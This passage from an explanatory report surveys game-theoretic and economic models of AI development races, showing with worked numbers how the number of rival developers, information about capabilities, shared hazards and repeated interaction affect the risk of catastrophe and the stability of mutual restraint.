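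If μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two developers, 67 percent with three, 80 percent with five and 90 percent with ten. The formula also implies that some races are safe up to a certain size. If μ is 4 and e is 1, all developers take every precaution when there are four or fewer of them, and a fifth raises the risk from zero to 20 percent.

### What developers know about one another

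If all developers know each other's capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the strongest developer and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning is worth about s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e to stay in front. With e = 1 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.2 and the risk is 80 percent. More developers usually means a smaller gap. With n developers, the average gap is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ for two developers and a sixth for five.

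In the third case, each developer knows only its own capability. It then chooses

s = c/(1 + e(n − 1)), or 1 if this is larger than 1

Weak developers cut corners because they are unlikely to win otherwise, while strong ones can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. The table gives the risk of disaster in all three cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity and importance of skill | Developers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
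|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 4 | 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 4 | 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when developers know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A developer in that position has to plan for an average situation. Once it learns more, it may find that it is level with a rival or too weak to win fairly, and in both situations it has a strong incentive to cut corners. A developer that finds itself far ahead can be more careful, but it can't be more than completely safe, so its extra care may not make up for the recklessness of others.

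#### When more developers lower the risk

In the column where each developer knows only its own capability, going from two developers to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent if μ is 1, but lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 percent if μ is 4. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak developers take risks when μ is 4, and that the strongest of five is less likely to be weak than the strongest of two.

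An added rival also makes developers of middling ability less careful. With e = 0.5, a developer cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5 when there are two developers, and below 3 when there are five. If μ is 4, the winner falls below that level 14 percent of the time with two developers and 24 percent of the time with five. But a winner who cuts corners causes a disaster a third of the time with two developers and only a sixth of the time with five, because the strongest of five usually falls only slightly short of the level at which it would take every precaution. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall chance of disaster of 4.7 percent with two developers and 4.0 percent with five.

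Adding developers lowers the risk only slightly, and only up to a point. With the same values, the risk is lowest, at about 3 percent, with three or four developers, and it rises to 34 percent with ten. Armstrong and colleagues still regard merging groups as the most helpful way to change their number. Splitting groups would help only in special cases, and the new groups would somehow have to forget what they knew about one another.

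#### Races with an element of luck

In the 2013 model, the smallest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this rule with one that leaves room for luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if m is 1, 77 percent if m is 6 and 98 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the rule becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues use.

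Less decisive races are usually safer, because a state gains little by cutting corners if luck mostly decides the winner. Luck also changes the effect of openness. For an enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44, sharing everyone's capabilities raises the risk, compared with keeping them private, only if m is above about 6. Below that, sharing lowers the risk, because states that know they are far apart compete less. The warning against openness therefore applies mainly late in a race, when everybody knows what remains to be done and a small lead is likely to decide the winner.

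Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Suppose that neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and that enmity is 0.9. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, both states choose a safety level 45 percent lower than if only the winner's mattered, unless they would have chosen complete safety anyway. Safety is now a public good, so each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. Their model has just two states, but the temptation to skimp on safety should grow with the number of developers whose systems can do harm.

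Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rapidly built more missiles. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented this rush. But accurate information can also make a state hurry. The launch of Sputnik revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in building satellites, and the United States launched its own within four months. The researchers chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases don't test it.

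The danger from a laggard also depends on how hostile it is. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work in which a wider gap between rivals raises the risk when the rivalry is bitter and lowers it when the rivalry is milder. An added rival that trails the leaders may therefore do little harm if it is a commercial competitor and much more if it is an enemy state.

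### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Adding a developer to the 2013 model leaves the others' capabilities unchanged, but in practice a new developer often takes staff, chips and investment from existing ones. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a market in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching human-level general AI first, and safety lowers the chance of catastrophe if it does.

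Their main result is that fragmentation makes the race both faster and more dangerous, even if the industry's total resources stay the same. As those resources are divided among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of what it has into speed. If ten companies replaced three and total spending stayed the same, the model would predict that transformative AI would come sooner and pose a higher risk when it arrived.

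The model also has a critical number of firms, above which the expected value of achieving human-level AI changes from positive to negative but firms still race. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it races, so it may as well race and hope to win.

A hypothetical example shows how staying in a dangerous race can be rational. Suppose that safe success is worth 100 to the winner, that a catastrophe costs every firm 100, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent. Even a firm certain to win then expects 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100, or −20. If ten equal firms race, each expects 4 from its one in ten chance of winning, minus 60 from the risk of catastrophe, or −56. A firm that drops out while the other nine continue at the same level of risk expects −60,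 so it does better by staying in. If all ten stopped, each would get 0.

This may be another reason some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while still building it, and it suggests that they could sincerely ask for regulation.

In this model, giving each firm more money or computing power always brings human-level AI closer, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer, because the firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk when there are few firms and reduce it when there are many.

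### Why a larger disaster may not slow anyone down

Two developers are enough to produce a race at negative expected value in the model by Tan, mentioned earlier for its finding that a harm shared equally by both rivals drops out of the choice between going first and going second. The model calls the range in which this happens the "suicide region". Suppose that the winner takes everything, that deploying the system costs I, that the system is safe with probability a, and that a disaster costs each developer D. If V is the value of a safe system, two thresholds matter:

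- Going first beats letting the rival go first if V is above I/a.
- Going first has a positive expected value if V is above (I + (1 − a)D)/a.

If I is 10, a is 80 percent and D is 100, the thresholds are 12.5 and 37.5. Between them, a developer expects to lose by deploying the system but deploys it anyway, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys. If D doubles to 200, the upper threshold rises to 62.5 and the lower one stays at 12.5. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which developers deploy at an expected loss, without making them hold back.

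The first threshold is lower when a developer believes a rival would build a worse version. If the developer thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's is 70 percent likely, and D is 100, that threshold falls to zero, so the developer would deploy a system of any value.

Tan expects the shared harm to drop out of each developer's decision in the same way with any number of developers. An added rival therefore doesn't change when each developer prefers to go first, but it increases the harm that each one ignores. In the first example, a planner who added up the interests of two developers would wait until V reached 62.5, and with five developers the planner would wait until 137.5. Neither figure includes harm to anyone outside the race.

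All this holds only if a rival would otherwise go ahead. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues has a critical number of firms, which suggests that this kind of trap may depend on a crowded market. But in Tan's model, two rivals are enough to create the trap if each is sure that the other will act.

### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) asks how much safer a month of delay would have to make the world before a developer accepted it. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Each of N developers chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys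 the business of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, they compete for a commercial prize, and a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

The model measures danger as a hazard added up over the whole period. A total hazard of H corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−H), so for small values the two are almost the same. Let V be the amount by which the total hazard would fall if every developer took one month longer. When a single developer takes a month longer, it compares the following:

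- The hazard falls by only V/N, because the developer contributes only one Nth of the danger.
- Its profits come a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
- Its rivals become more likely to win the prize, which costs it κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain.

The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle

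V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule, which limits every frontier developer at once, has a much lower hurdle. If all of them slow down together, nobody's odds of winning change and the whole reduction in hazard counts, so a month's delay is worthwhile once V reaches r. The two hurdles differ by (N − 1)r, which comes from the hazard externality, plus κ(N − 1)π, which comes from the contest for the prize.

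In the main scenario, r is 0.25 percent a month and κ is 0.075, which means that a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The prize is worth three times the business that each developer keeps if it loses, so π is 0.5 with three developers and falls as more join. The next table gives the resulting hurdles in percent a month.

| | Discounting | Hazard externality | Contest | Hurdle | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
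|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 developers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 developers | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 developers | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 5 developers | 0.25 | 1.00 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In this scenario, each extra month of delay is worth less than the one before. Developers slow down until the value of another month falls to their hurdle, so they go faster when the hurdle is higher. With four or five developers, the hurdle is so high that they put everything except the 5 percent for safety into capability research. Adding a fifth developer doesn't change the risk because the first four can't go any faster.

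Adding a third developer raises the risk the most, by 22 percentage points. The common rule in the table is the best one for the developers themselves, since it leaves out benefits to customers and harm to outsiders. It is also extreme, delaying arrival from 18 months to almost six years. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the lowest chance of catastrophe it can achieve is 47 percent.

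#### Prize or externality?

The contest makes up most of the hurdle, but its share of the risk depends on whether it is removed first or second. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe with three developers would fall from 75 to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between the original chance and the chance under the common rule. If each developer instead took full account of the danger it created but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall to 33 percent, and removing the contest after that would close only 39 percent of the original gap. The order matters because the contest and the disregard for danger multiply each other's effects. A developer that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives the prize three times as much weight relative to that danger.

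Gan averages the two orders and attributes about 65 percent of the gap to the contest. Either remedy alone would therefore greatly reduce the risk in this scenario. Requiring every developer to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety would achieve less. The risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent, because developers would respond by racing faster. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

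### One developer slows down, or everyone publishes

Suppose only one of the three developers adopts the pace of the common rule. Its two rivals then reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint by one developer achieves a similar fraction of the joint reduction. If one developer cuts its share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so.

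An 18-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe would still be a large reduction for one company to achieve. But the restrained developer gives up most of its chance of winning the prize, and in the model it would gain by speeding up again.

Rivals may also respond to a small amount of restraint by going faster. When one developer drops back, each of the others becomes more likely to win. Each then has more to protect, which is a reason for caution, but an extra month's head start also improves its chances by more than before, which is a reason for speed. In Gan's model, with N developers, the reason for caution is stronger only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that a losing developer keeps. This is always true with two developers, but the prize must be worth more than 3 times that business with three developers, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five. One company's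 restraint is therefore less likely to encourage restraint in others as the number of developers grows. The Harris School article reports a more hopeful result from the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to a slower and safer course.

In Gan's model, full openness slows developers to the same pace as the common rule, without any agreement on speed. If every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable, all of them work from the same frontier, so nobody can get ahead and the contest disappears. The hazard externality disappears too, because a developer's research brings everyone's arrival forward and raises the shared danger in the same proportion. Each developer's hurdle is therefore r, as under the common rule.

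In practice, publication would fall short of this ideal. A company that delays publication by a few months gets a head start, secret research restores the motive to race, and foreign rivals can also read the results. The model also leaves out misuse, which becomes easier as dangerous capabilities spread.

This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowing more about rivals can raise the risk, because the two studies concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues studied information about each rival's strength, which can reveal that a rival is close enough to catch. Gan studies sharing the research itself, which removes the reason to get ahead. A company that publishes impressive test scores but keeps its methods secret is sharing the first kind, which can make a race worse.

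### How much depends on the scenario

Gan's percentages rest on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the 18 months come from a worked example that AI Futures Project based on its own judgements. Gan also assumes that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research, and chooses κ so that the model reproduces that share. The 75 percent in the row for three developers is therefore an input, from which the model calculates how the risk would change if the number of developers or the rules changed.

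Those changes depend heavily on the inputs. If a head start mattered half as much, the risk with three developers would be 49 percent, slightly lower than with two developers in the main scenario. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent, a common rule would lower the risk to about 4 percent, and the contest would account for less than half of the difference. If the chance at full speed were below about 12 percent, no value of κ would make developers choose the assumed pace, because they would go faster even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophic outcomes. Those estimates aren't specifically for a race at full speed, so they aren't directly comparable, but this version of the model may well not work for the views many researchers hold.

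The table also assumes that an added developer brings no extra danger of its own. With three developers, each contributes a third of the hazard, and with five, each contributes a fifth. Gan does this to isolate the effect on incentives, but a real newcomer would train its own systems, and any of them could go wrong.

If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of danger at any given pace, the hurdle stops rising after the third developer. With the same values as before, it is 7.5 percent a month with two developers, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. Each developer slows down slightly when a fourth and a fifth enter, because the prize makes up a smaller part of what the industry stands to gain. The total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one developer to five. Five developers have the same hurdle as two, so each goes at the same pace, and the total hazard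 is two and a half times as large because there are two and a half times as many developers. In this version, most of the added danger comes from having more places where something can go wrong, and little comes from extra pressure on each developer.

### What "more rivals, more risk" assumes

| Model | What an added rival does | Assumptions behind the result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Makes each developer less likely to win, so its own carelessness costs it less | Only the winner's system is dangerous, and the top score always wins. A few extra rivals can lower the risk if skill matters a lot and capabilities are private |
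| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Moves resources from safety to speed | The industry's total resources stay the same |
| Tan | Leaves each developer's reason to go first unchanged | Someone is about to deploy anyway, and a disaster hurts all equally |
| Gan, with total danger fixed at a given pace | Strengthens each developer's reasons for speed | An extra developer adds no danger of its own |
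| Gan, with danger fixed per developer | Adds another source of danger, while each developer may slow down | The danger from one developer doesn't depend on how many others there are |

These assumptions fit different events. If researchers leave a large company, take investors with them and start a competitor, they split the industry's resources among more companies, much as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume. If a government funds a new national AI company with money that would otherwise have been spent outside the industry, the industry's total resources grow, and Gan's version with a fixed danger per developer is closer. A merged company keeps the resources of both firms and could become a stronger contender, so a merger doesn't simply reverse the arrival of a newcomer.

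Also, none of the models in the table lets actors watch their rivals and respond over time. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms decide at every moment whether to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the level of technology at which a firm would rather stop than go on alone. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms. Each firm that stops knows the rest will see it, and the last one left has no reason to continue. More rivals therefore need not mean an endless race, provided that all firms can observe one another and trust one another to be rational. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium even with two firms. A related model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets two firms change their speed instead of only stopping.

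The models also differ on which rivals matter. When capabilities are public in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety depends only on the gap between the top two, so a developer clearly in third place or lower has no effect. In Gan's contest, a developer that arrives six months after the leader still has about 64 percent of the leader's chance of winning the prize. If commercial leadership works as it does in Gan's main scenario, followers now a few months behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already add to the pressure on those three companies. If instead being first decides everything and everyone knows the order, the danger depends mostly on how close the top two are.

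## When mutual restraint can hold and what more parties do to it

Rivals who distrust each other can still hold back for years without a government to force them, provided they interact repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each developer gets 3 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. Suppose two developers play this game every quarter, and each holds back until the other races, then races forever. A developer that races first gains 1 point that quarter and loses 2 points in every later one, compared with holding back. It does at least as well by holding back if a point next quarter is worth at least a third of a point now. Economists call this weight the discount factor, which is 0 for somebody who cares only about the present and 1 for somebody who values next quarter as much as this one.

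Most research on such arrangements concerns firms that keep prices high. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain how firms can do this without speaking to each other. The firms have to notice soon enough when one of them cheats, and the others must still want to retaliate at that point. The retaliation also has to cost the cheater more than it gained by cheating.

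### Two firms and a moving safety line

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Fudenberg and Koh published in September 2026, applies this reasoning to AI. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. Safety, meaning the state of alignment research and of society's readiness, advances at a fixed speed g that is slower than the firms can go. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety:

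D = max(A₁, A₂) − X

Here A₁ and A₂ are the firms' capabilities and X is the level of safety. There is no risk while D is zero or less. When D is above zero, both firms face a hazard of disaster that stays level or rises as D grows, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

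The paper compares racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. Under pacing, two firms that are level with each other and with safety both advance at speed g, so the risk stays at zero. If one firm is ahead, the other catches up at full speed while the leader decides when to slow down and wait.

Which of the two can last depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard at which a race from the safety line would be as bad as the real race.

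| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two borders | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

At the lower border, both firms are indifferent between racing together and pacing together. Racing makes their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) but exposes them to the hazard. If the extra growth outweighs the hazard, either firm gains by breaking an agreement to pace.

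The upper border concerns a leader whose rival races no matter what. If the leader slows to the pace of safety for a while, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. When the hazard exceeds the lost growth, the leader slows down even though its rival keeps racing, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the borders, the firms are in a stag hunt. Both would prefer mutual pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races earns only 1.5 percent more by racing at once than by slowing down until the rival catches up, but that is enough to make it race. This middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other.

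As an invented example, suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 40 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 30 percent. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as the firms can, and that the hazard is the same at any distance above the safety line. The borders are then 5 and 20 percent a year. Two firms that estimate the hazard at 3 percent will race, and two that estimate it at 10 percent may race or hold back.

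Faster progress on safety favours pacing. It makes racing less dangerous, but it also reduces the growth that firms give up by keeping to the pace of safety, and this second effect is at least as large. If safety advanced at 80 percent of full speed in the example, the borders would fall to 2 and 8 percent. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience if the hazard grows during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous years.

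Whether restraint holds also depends on the starting point. If capability is already far ahead of safety, firms prefer to race, because a pause long enough for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave them exposed for too long. Pacing that would have worked earlier may no longer be possible.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. The paper therefore adds a version in which a model affects profits and risk, and becomes visible to the rival, only after a lag. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead during the lag, before its rival responds. The rival may start racing when it finds out, but it cannot undo that lead.

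Pacing fails at any lag when the hazard is below the lower border, and it can last at any lag when the effective hazard is above the upper border. In between, it can last only if the lag is short enough. In the invented example, where firms discount future profits by 20 percent a year, pacing can last with a lag of up to about 5 months if the hazard is 6 percent a year, 11 months if it is 7 percent, and 28 months if it is 10 percent. A delay of a few months therefore matters most when firms are barely worried enough to slow down. Racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

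Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, an American research organisation, follow their internal work.

Faster detection does not always help, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. The firms might stop in two ways. One firm can stop first and hope that the other follows, which is safer if the other finds out quickly. Or both can stop on an agreed date. But if each firm can quickly see whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to carry on past that date until it sees the other stop, because it loses little by waiting to check.

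In one numerical example, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Even that little trust can be enough because the assumed hazard is very high. If a firm takes more than 2.3 units of time on average to learn that its rival has stopped, stopping on an agreed date can work. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, stopping first is worthwhile. Between those values, neither method works, and the firms race until disaster. So a modest improvement in monitoring could break an agreement that a large improvement would have made secure.

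Both models have only two firms. The argument that firms stop when they can observe each other instantly extends to larger groups, but it is an open question how the three regions or the effects of secrecy and distrust would change with ten firms. Trust would probably be harder to establish. If a firm is 90 percent sure it can trust each rival, and these judgments are independent, it is 90 percent sure it can trust all its rivals when there are two firms, 66 percent sure when there are five, and 39 percent sure when there are ten.

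### What numbers do to a cartel

Economists know more about how numbers affect price cartels. Suppose n identical firms share a profit of π in each period. Each gets π/n for as long as the cartel lasts. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all of π once, and the price war that follows leaves everybody with nothing. If δ is the discount factor, loyalty is worth (π/n)/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth π. Loyalty is at least as good if

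δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Each added firm makes cheating more attractive because a cheater has more customers to take from others and a smaller share of future profits to lose. The last column of the table shows how long firms can take to notice a breach and respond before cheating becomes profitable, assuming they discount profits at 10 percent a year.

| Firms | Lowest discount factor | Highest interest rate per period | Longest delay at 10% a year |
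|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 7.3 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% | 1.1 years |

By this measure even ten firms could restrain one another, since a price cut is unlikely to go unnoticed for a year. But the threshold shows only that cooperation is possible, and Ivaldi and colleagues point out that theory offers little basis for predicting whether firms will actually settle on it. They find it intuitive that larger groups have more trouble reaching an understanding, but note that economists have written little on the question.

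The formula is less encouraging for AI because a developer that reaches a decisive breakthrough could end the contest before its rivals can retaliate. If the chance of this in each period is h, and firms don't otherwise discount the future, the discount factor is 1 − h. Two firms can then cooperate if h is at most 50 percent, but ten can do so only if it is at most 10 percent. Ivaldi and colleagues likewise list innovation among the factors that make collusion harder.

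Small firms are the most likely to cheat. A firm with a share s of the profit keeps to the agreement only if its discount factor δ is at least 1 − s, so a firm with 5 percent of the market needs a discount factor of at least 0.95, however many other firms there are. Market shares usually reflect differences in cost or quality, and the formula doesn't capture the full effect of those differences. Still, it suggests that an AI developer with few customers would be harder to keep in an agreement than one of the leaders.

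The prospect of new entrants can weaken cooperation before they arrive. If new firms are going to compete away the profits, the existing ones have less to lose from a price war. In *Sustaining Collusion in Growing Markets*, Vasconcelos shows that the prospect of an entrant can completely undermine a cartel in a growing market, even if the firms could cooperate perfectly once the entrant had joined them. Three leading AI developers who expect several others to catch up within a year or two may likewise find it harder to cooperate now than three who expect no newcomers.

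### Group size in the laboratory

*Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001; journal version 2004) tested the effect of the number of firms by comparing laboratory markets with two, three, four and five firms under otherwise comparable rules. Participants chose how much to produce, and a larger total meant a lower price.

In a textbook market where price falls to cost at a total output of 100, firms earn the most together by producing 50. If each firm instead chooses its most profitable output given what the others produce, the equilibrium total for n firms is 100 × n/(n + 1), which is 67 for two firms, 75 for three, 80 for four and 83 for five. Output below the equilibrium is a sign of cooperation. Huck and colleagues found some cooperation in markets with two firms. Markets with three firms tended to produce the equilibrium amount, while those with four or five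 were never collusive and typically produced that amount or more.

Later experiments mostly agree. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021) lists one that reproduced the difference between two firms and four, and another in which cooperation rose as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. The difference between two firms and three was weaker, and it was not significant when the participants were managers. Participants in these experiments could not talk to one another. Time also helps participants cooperate. When Friedman, Huck, Oprea and Weidenholzer (2015) let groups of two and three play for 1,200 periods, the groups were very competitive at first and slowly became more cooperative. AI developers make far fewer decisions about major models, so they may not get the chance to learn to cooperate this way.

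*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports a second famous experiment, this one without the temptation to cheat. Groups of 14 to 16 people played a weakest-link game in which each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7. Everybody earned more when the lowest number in the group was higher, but each person earned less the further their own number was above it. Any number was therefore an equilibrium if everybody chose it, and of these seven equilibria, 7 was the best for everybody and 1 the worst. The large groups soon fell to 1, while most pairs who kept playing together reached 7.

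Group size matters so much here because each player in a larger group has to be surer of every other player. Suppose a player's score is twice the lowest number anyone in the group chooses, minus the player's own number. Everyone scores 7 if all choose 7, and 1 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 loses 5 points. If players consider only 1 and 7, choosing 7 is worthwhile when the chance that all the others will do so is above 50 percent. A player in a pair therefore needs to be only 50 percent sure of the other, while a player in a group of 15 needs to be 95 percent sure of each of the other 14.

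Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, also attributes the pattern to uncertainty about what others will do. Some other economists think such failures are the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Unlike the participants, AI developers can talk to each other and watch each other, and both should help. But the result shows that restraint may still fail in a large group even if no one gains by racing while others hold back, the change that turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

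### Why large treaties tend to be weak

Cooperation between governments is harder in one respect, because no court can make a sovereign state join a treaty. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that treaties without an outside enforcer achieve little when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, traced the problem to the threat meant to keep countries in the treaty. In the model, if z countries cooperate, each of them gets −c + dz and each of the others gets bz. The next table uses b = d = 3 and c = 4.

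| | Two countries | Five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 2 each | 11 each |
| One country defects while the rest cooperate: the defector gets | 3 | 12 |
| One country defects while the rest cooperate: each of the rest gets | −1 | 8 |
| Everyone defects | 0 | 0 |

With two countries, the threat to stop cooperating after a defection is believable, because the injured country would rather stop than be exploited. With five, the four injured countries still get 8 each if they keep cooperating and nothing if they punish the defector by stopping, so they would rather overlook the breach. A country that foresees this has no reason to fear the threat.

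Full cooperation among N countries can last only if

N ≤ (b + c)/d

In the example, the limit is two countries. If b is 2, d is 3 and c is 10, the limit is four. If b and d are 1 and c is 149, the limit is 150, but then each of the 150 countries gains only 1 from cooperating. In this model, large groups can cooperate fully only when they gain little by it.

Barrett called this the paradox of cooperation. Finus, Furini and Rohrer (2024), in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, gave a full mathematical proof of what others had mostly shown by simulation. *The Efficacy of International Environmental Agreements when Adaptation Matters*, by the same economists, finds that the paradox also holds in nearly all cases when countries can protect themselves from climate change as well as prevent it. But the paradox does not always hold. Larry Karp and Leo Simon showed in 2013 that less standard assumptions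 about costs can lead to larger coalitions, and real countries usually comply with the treaties they sign even when breaking them carries no penalty.

Nearly every country belongs to the Montreal Protocol, which bans chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In Barrett's account it fits the theory, because the benefit of a ban was so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country had acted. The treaty had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members. It did the second by restricting trade with non-members. This case is close to the region in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* where only pacing lasts. If AI developers came to fear a disaster that much, an agreement would be easy to keep and less necessary.

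Barrett's objection also applies to a threat to race forever after a breach. Two developers who had started to race might both gain by agreeing to slow down again, and if each expects this, the threat deters them less. Barrett's remedy is a strategy called Getting-Even, under which a country that cheated for 20 periods has to cooperate for 20 periods while the others do not. An AI developer that broke the agreement would have to wait while the others caught up. Getting-Even works for any two players, but with more than two, the limit on N applies again.

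Companies in one country have an advantage over states here because, where the law allows them to cooperate, they can sign a contract that a court can enforce. The limit therefore matters most for agreements between governments and between companies whose cooperation no court will uphold.

### What else becomes harder

Monitoring takes more work in a larger group. If ten developers each monitor their nine rivals, they have to make 90 checks, whereas a shared inspector would make only ten. But a shared inspector works only if all ten developers trust it with their secrets, which is harder when they answer to different governments.

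Mistaken suspicions also become more frequent as the number of parties grows. A cartel member whose sales fall often can't tell whether a rival has secretly cut its price or customers have simply bought less. Developers would have similar trouble telling whether a sudden jump in a rival's test scores came from a breach or from a clever idea within the rules. Suppose each developer has a 1 percent chance each month of appearing to break the agreement when it hasn't, and that one such case ends the agreement. The agreement then lasts about 50 months on average with two developers, 20 months with five and 10 months with ten.

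Cartels can limit this damage with temporary price wars, and Ivaldi and colleagues cite research on an American railway cartel in the 1880s as an example. Afterwards the firms can return to high prices. A temporary AI race is harder to reverse, because the developers would keep the capabilities they had gained.

A larger group also has more trouble agreeing on what is fair. Equal speeds would keep every developer in its current place, which suits the leader but gives a developer in ninth place little reason to sign. Equal capability would require the leader to wait for the others to catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the leader has only one rival to wait for, but even that can take a while. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and the follower is six months of full-speed progress behind, the leader has to keep to the pace of safety for a year while the follower closes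 the gap at full speed. With ten developers, it would have to wait for the slowest of the other nine.

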